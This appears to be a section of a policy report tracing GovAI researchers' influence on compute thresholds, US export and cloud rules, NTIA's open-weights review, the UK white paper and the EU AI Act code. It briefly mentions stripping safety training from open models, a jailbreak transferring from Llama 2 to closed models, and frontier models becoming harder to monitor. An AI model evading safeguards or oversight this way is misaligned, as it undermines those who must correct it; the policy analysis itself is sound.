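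This is a good reply if the aim is to watch whoever is furthest ahead, but a weaker one if the worry is a specific danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a stronger model exists, although defences may have improved by then. A threshold that rises with the frontier would stop covering such a model, while a falling one would keep covering it but also catch more and more developers, many of them harmless. Sastry and colleagues wanted regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, but regulators would still have to decide which of these problems matters more.

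Specialised models are a harder case for compute rules. In 2022 Heim and Anderljung gave DeepMind's AlphaFold as an example of a leading model that used a lot of compute, though they noted that protein folding needed much less than language. By 2024 AlphaFold 2 had become a counterexample, because it predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, less than 1% of GPT-4's total. Modifying a finished model can take even less compute. Researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues conceded that compute rules can't reliably cover such cases and that governments would need other policies for them.

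### Reporting thresholds and customer checks

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the order's reporting requirement a regular duty. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would report every quarter on models above 10²⁶ operations, including their plans for the next six months. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second would also report. At 30% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

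President Trump revoked the order four months later, and no final version of the reporting rule is known. Compute thresholds remain in use elsewhere in 2026. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵.

In January 2024 BIS also proposed a KYC rule for US cloud providers, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The instruction to write the rule came from an executive order of 19 January 2021, before any of the GovAI submissions, so its resemblance to GovAI's proposal is weak evidence of influence. The designs also differ, since Schuett and colleagues wanted checks on very large purchases, while BIS proposed identity checks for foreign customers out of concern about cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*,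 an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

Customer checks entered export policy in a different way, when BIS relaxed its controls on chips for China in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Sellers applying for a licence must describe the buyer's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

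### The 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls on chips did not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips in another country and using them over the internet. Heim and Egan had commented on this gap in 2023. BIS addressed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

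Under the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

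"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, they would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than the frontier developers Schuett and colleagues had in mind, but only customers with ties to particular countries. BIS is accepting public comments on it until 19 January 2027.

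## Where did they stand on open weights, the UK white paper and the EU's rules?

GovAI is not known to have responded to the main consultations on any of these three subjects, but its researchers had views on all of them and included some of those views in submissions on other topics. Anderljung also helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### Is open-sourcing a model democratic?

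Schuett and colleagues ended their July 2023 reply to the White House with a short section on AI and democracy, in which they rejected the idea that "democratizing AI" means developers should open-source frontier models. They acknowledged that open-sourcing makes it easier for outsiders to evaluate a model and reduces big technology companies' control over the future of AI. But anyone with the right technical background, such as a computer science graduate student, can remove an open model's safety restrictions and adapt it for malicious use. A developer that later discovers a serious problem can't take the model back.

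These authors saw democratizing AI mainly as distributing its benefits fairly. They wanted people to have easy access to safe tools, a share of the profits, and a say in decisions such as how much risk is acceptable when a company releases a model. A company could do all of this without publishing its weights. It could also withdraw access later, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

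The authors took a fairly mild position on open weights. They wrote that open-sourcing frontier models is "not always desirable", but they didn't ask for a ban or say which capabilities should rule out open release. They wanted the assessed risk to determine how a developer deploys any frontier model, with options ranging from no restrictions to no deployment. Under that rule, a developer would have to justify open release like any other form of deployment.

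### What NTIA asked about open weights

In February 2024 NTIA published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the request for comment that Executive Order 14110 required. NTIA asked how to define "widely available", for instance whether 10,000 recipients would be enough. It also asked how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other software, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and what kinds of regulation might help. Respondents had 30 days, and NTIA received 332 comments.

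GovAI's research reached NTIA anyway. The request cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a GovAI paper whose lead author, Elizabeth Seger, had co-signed the reply to the White House. NTIA cited the paper there in support of a benefit of open models, namely that they help to share access to AI more widely. In its final report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency cited the same paper for three risks:

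- People with direct access to a model's weights can remove its safety features.
- Safeguards that work when users reach a model through an API don't reliably work once they have the weights.
- Open models can help people attack closed ones. One method of getting around the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

NTIA's report also cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. NTIA's staff therefore knew some of GovAI's arguments without needing a comment from it. However, citing a paper for a technical point doesn't mean accepting its policy advice.

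### Riskier than what?

Many respondents wanted NTIA to judge open models by their "marginal risk". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and his co-signatories defined this as how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or with older technologies such as search engines. If a model only provides information that people could easily have found online, publishing its weights adds little risk. Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla also favoured this approach, and GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

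NTIA adopted the idea and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must differ between open and closed models. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies and from AI models outside the executive order's definition. It must also come from future models and go beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

This is a sensible test of a restriction on open weights, because a restriction can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. But the third condition could miss a gradual build-up of risk. If each of ten successive open models is 5% riskier than the last, each release adds little risk, but the tenth model is 63% riskier than the model that was public at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

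The test also depends on evidence that may come too late. NTIA acknowledged that most research examines models that are already public and reveals relatively little about future ones. A government might therefore learn that a model is too dangerous to be open only after thousands of people have copied it. Schuett and colleagues' point about irreversibility matters most here. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, so waiting has some value when the risks are very uncertain. But waiting also deprives everyone who would have used the open model in the meantime, including safety researchers outside large AI companies.

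OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two closed models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour closed models, but the technical point is correct.

### NTIA's decision to monitor

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, if necessary by restricting access to models. Monitoring could include compulsory audits and disclosures, "if appropriate", for both open and closed models. NTIA's position on audits was therefore closer to what GovAI's researchers had requested in 2023 than its decision on open weights might suggest.

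Under the plan, officials would study the best closed models, because open models were likely to show similar abilities months or years later. Respondents disagreed about the length of this lag. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI thought the lag was shrinking, and said that an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate.

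Eight months is a short time for a government to act. NTIA took about five months to get from its questions to its report, and any restriction still had to be written after that.

Some dangerous models might also be too small for the executive order's definition. Evo, a model for designing biological sequences, has 7 billion parameters, below the minimum of tens of billions. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, within a month of Evo's release somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final". NTIA accepted that the minimum size was a problem and wanted officials to consider sufficiently capable biological design tools of any size.

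NTIA's judgement of the risks is now out of date. In July 2024 it wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought future models might, and models have improved a great deal since. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. An American rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, a problem RAND, a research organisation, raised in its comment to NTIA.

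### The UK white paper

In March 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper on regulating AI. It proposed that existing regulators apply five shared principles, such as safety and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own sectors, with help from a new central team in government. In its consultation, *AI regulation* (2023), DSIT asked about these plans, foundation models, and who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm. It received 409 written responses.

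In 2022, Anderljung expected that GovAI would probably respond to an earlier government paper on the same subject. GovAI isn't among the 207 respondents named in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's reply to the consultation. But that list covers only respondents who used the online survey and agreed to be named. DSIT also analysed 150 emailed responses without naming the senders, so GovAI could have sent one of them.

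GovAI did publish a proposal for the UK in 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a foundation model information-sharing regime for the UK*. Anderljung was not an author, but he and his co-signatories cited it when they suggested a voluntary pilot to the White House. In Schuett and colleagues' version, the government would encourage developers to share information about only the few models that used especially large amounts of compute or had especially general capabilities. Developers could share it before training and throughout training and deployment. Anderljung's signature on the letter about the UK compute review showed that he also thought Britain needed some rules aimed at developers themselves.

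By February 2024 DSIT partly agreed. It still preferred to regulate most AI according to how people use it, but accepted that this worked poorly for highly capable general-purpose systems. No single regulator is responsible for a model that hospitals and recruiters both use, and the organisations using it may be unable to find or fix its flaws. DSIT gave the fictional example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's foundation model. The model's training data is biased, so the tool discriminates against applicants, but the law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable.

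DSIT therefore made a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. It suggested identifying these systems by both training compute and capability tests, and updating the thresholds as AI improved. This is close to what GovAI's researchers had recommended, but they disagreed with DSIT about timing. DSIT would consider legislation only if it lacked confidence in voluntary measures and thought existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks. It would also need to be confident that new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

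Those conditions are hard to meet, especially for a government that admits it doesn't fully understand what the most powerful systems can do. Anderljung and colleagues had already judged self-regulation insufficient, and DSIT itself wrote that competition between companies could weaken voluntary measures and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. But DSIT worried that rules written too early would miss the real risks or quickly become outdated. That worry is reasonable for detailed safety rules, but it is a weaker objection to a reporting duty, since information from developers would help a government write better rules later.

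In the meantime, companies gave the government some information voluntarily. At its request, seven frontier AI companies published their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Leading companies also promised the new AI Safety Institute priority access to their models for testing. These arrangements resemble the information-sharing that GovAI's researchers wanted, but a company could withdraw from them without breaking the law.

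DSIT was as tentative about open release as Schuett and colleagues had been. It described open release as beneficial overall, but saw growing agreement that the most powerful models, including those intended for open release, needed testing first. It said it still had to work out whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release.

The Conservative government that wrote the reply lost office in July 2024 without introducing a bill to create these duties. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. This matters because a policy of waiting for evidence depends heavily on testers being able to find it.

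### Use and capability in the EU's AI Act

The EU had faced the same problem with regulating AI by its uses. In June 2023 Thornton and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act in the appendix to their NTIA response, where they answered a question about useful laws in other countries. They liked the Act's tiers of risk, which would let regulators be strict with dangerous systems without burdening harmless ones. But the draft assigned a system to a tier only by its use, such as critical infrastructure or human resources.

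They wanted the tier to also depend on how many people a system affects, how capable it is, and how well aligned it is, which would give companies a reason to make their systems safer. Alignment is the hardest of these to put into law. Elsewhere in the same response, they wrote that no reliable tests existed for whether an AI system had certain desirable features, so a regulator in 2023 would have struggled to give a company credit for alignment.

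The final Act still has tiers based on use, but it adds separate rules for general-purpose AI models. According to a recital quoted in *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, these models should be defined by their generality and their ability to perform many different tasks competently. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Models above the Act's compute threshold are presumed to qualify, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. The criteria include the number of users, so the Act now takes account of two of the three factors that Thornton and colleagues wanted, but not alignment. Their proposal is unlikely to have caused the change, since it was in an appendix sent to an American agency.

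### From commenting to drafting

The Act leaves much of the detail about how developers should meet these duties to a code of practice. In the summer of 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI, held a consultation to inform the code. It invited submissions from anyone with relevant expertise, particularly academics, independent experts, companies and civil society (questionnaire reproduced in COMMUNIA, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, 2024). It received almost 430 submissions. In April 2025 the Commission consulted again, this time on guidelines explaining key concepts in the rules (European Commission, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

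On 30 September 2024 the European Commission (2024) named Anderljung as a vice-chair of the working group on internal risk management and governance at AI companies. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, was the other vice-chair. Anderljung had been writing to governments about the group's subject since his first submission to NIST in 2022.

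As a vice-chair, Anderljung received other people's submissions. He and the other chairs and vice-chairs drew on the consultation to write the first draft of the code (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Participants discussed the draft in meetings and sent the chairs 354 written comments, according to the Commission. A second draft followed in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The Commission received the final version on 10 July, a few months later than it had planned.

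Helping to draft the EU's code of practice gave Anderljung more influence over the wording than a consultation response could, but less freedom to put forward his own views. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of the experts, including Anderljung, are named on the title page of the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Their job was to combine other people's contributions into a single text. The companies that would have to follow the code had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A commitment in the chapter is therefore much weaker evidence of what Anderljung thinks than a submission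 he signed with two or three colleagues.

His role may also help explain why there is no known GovAI response to the 2025 consultation. By then he had spent more than six months working with the AI Office, and a submission from his own organisation might have looked awkward. His colleagues could still have replied without him, as Heim did on chip exports.

The code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must still meet the Act's legal duties in another way. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it could start enforcing those duties, including with fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
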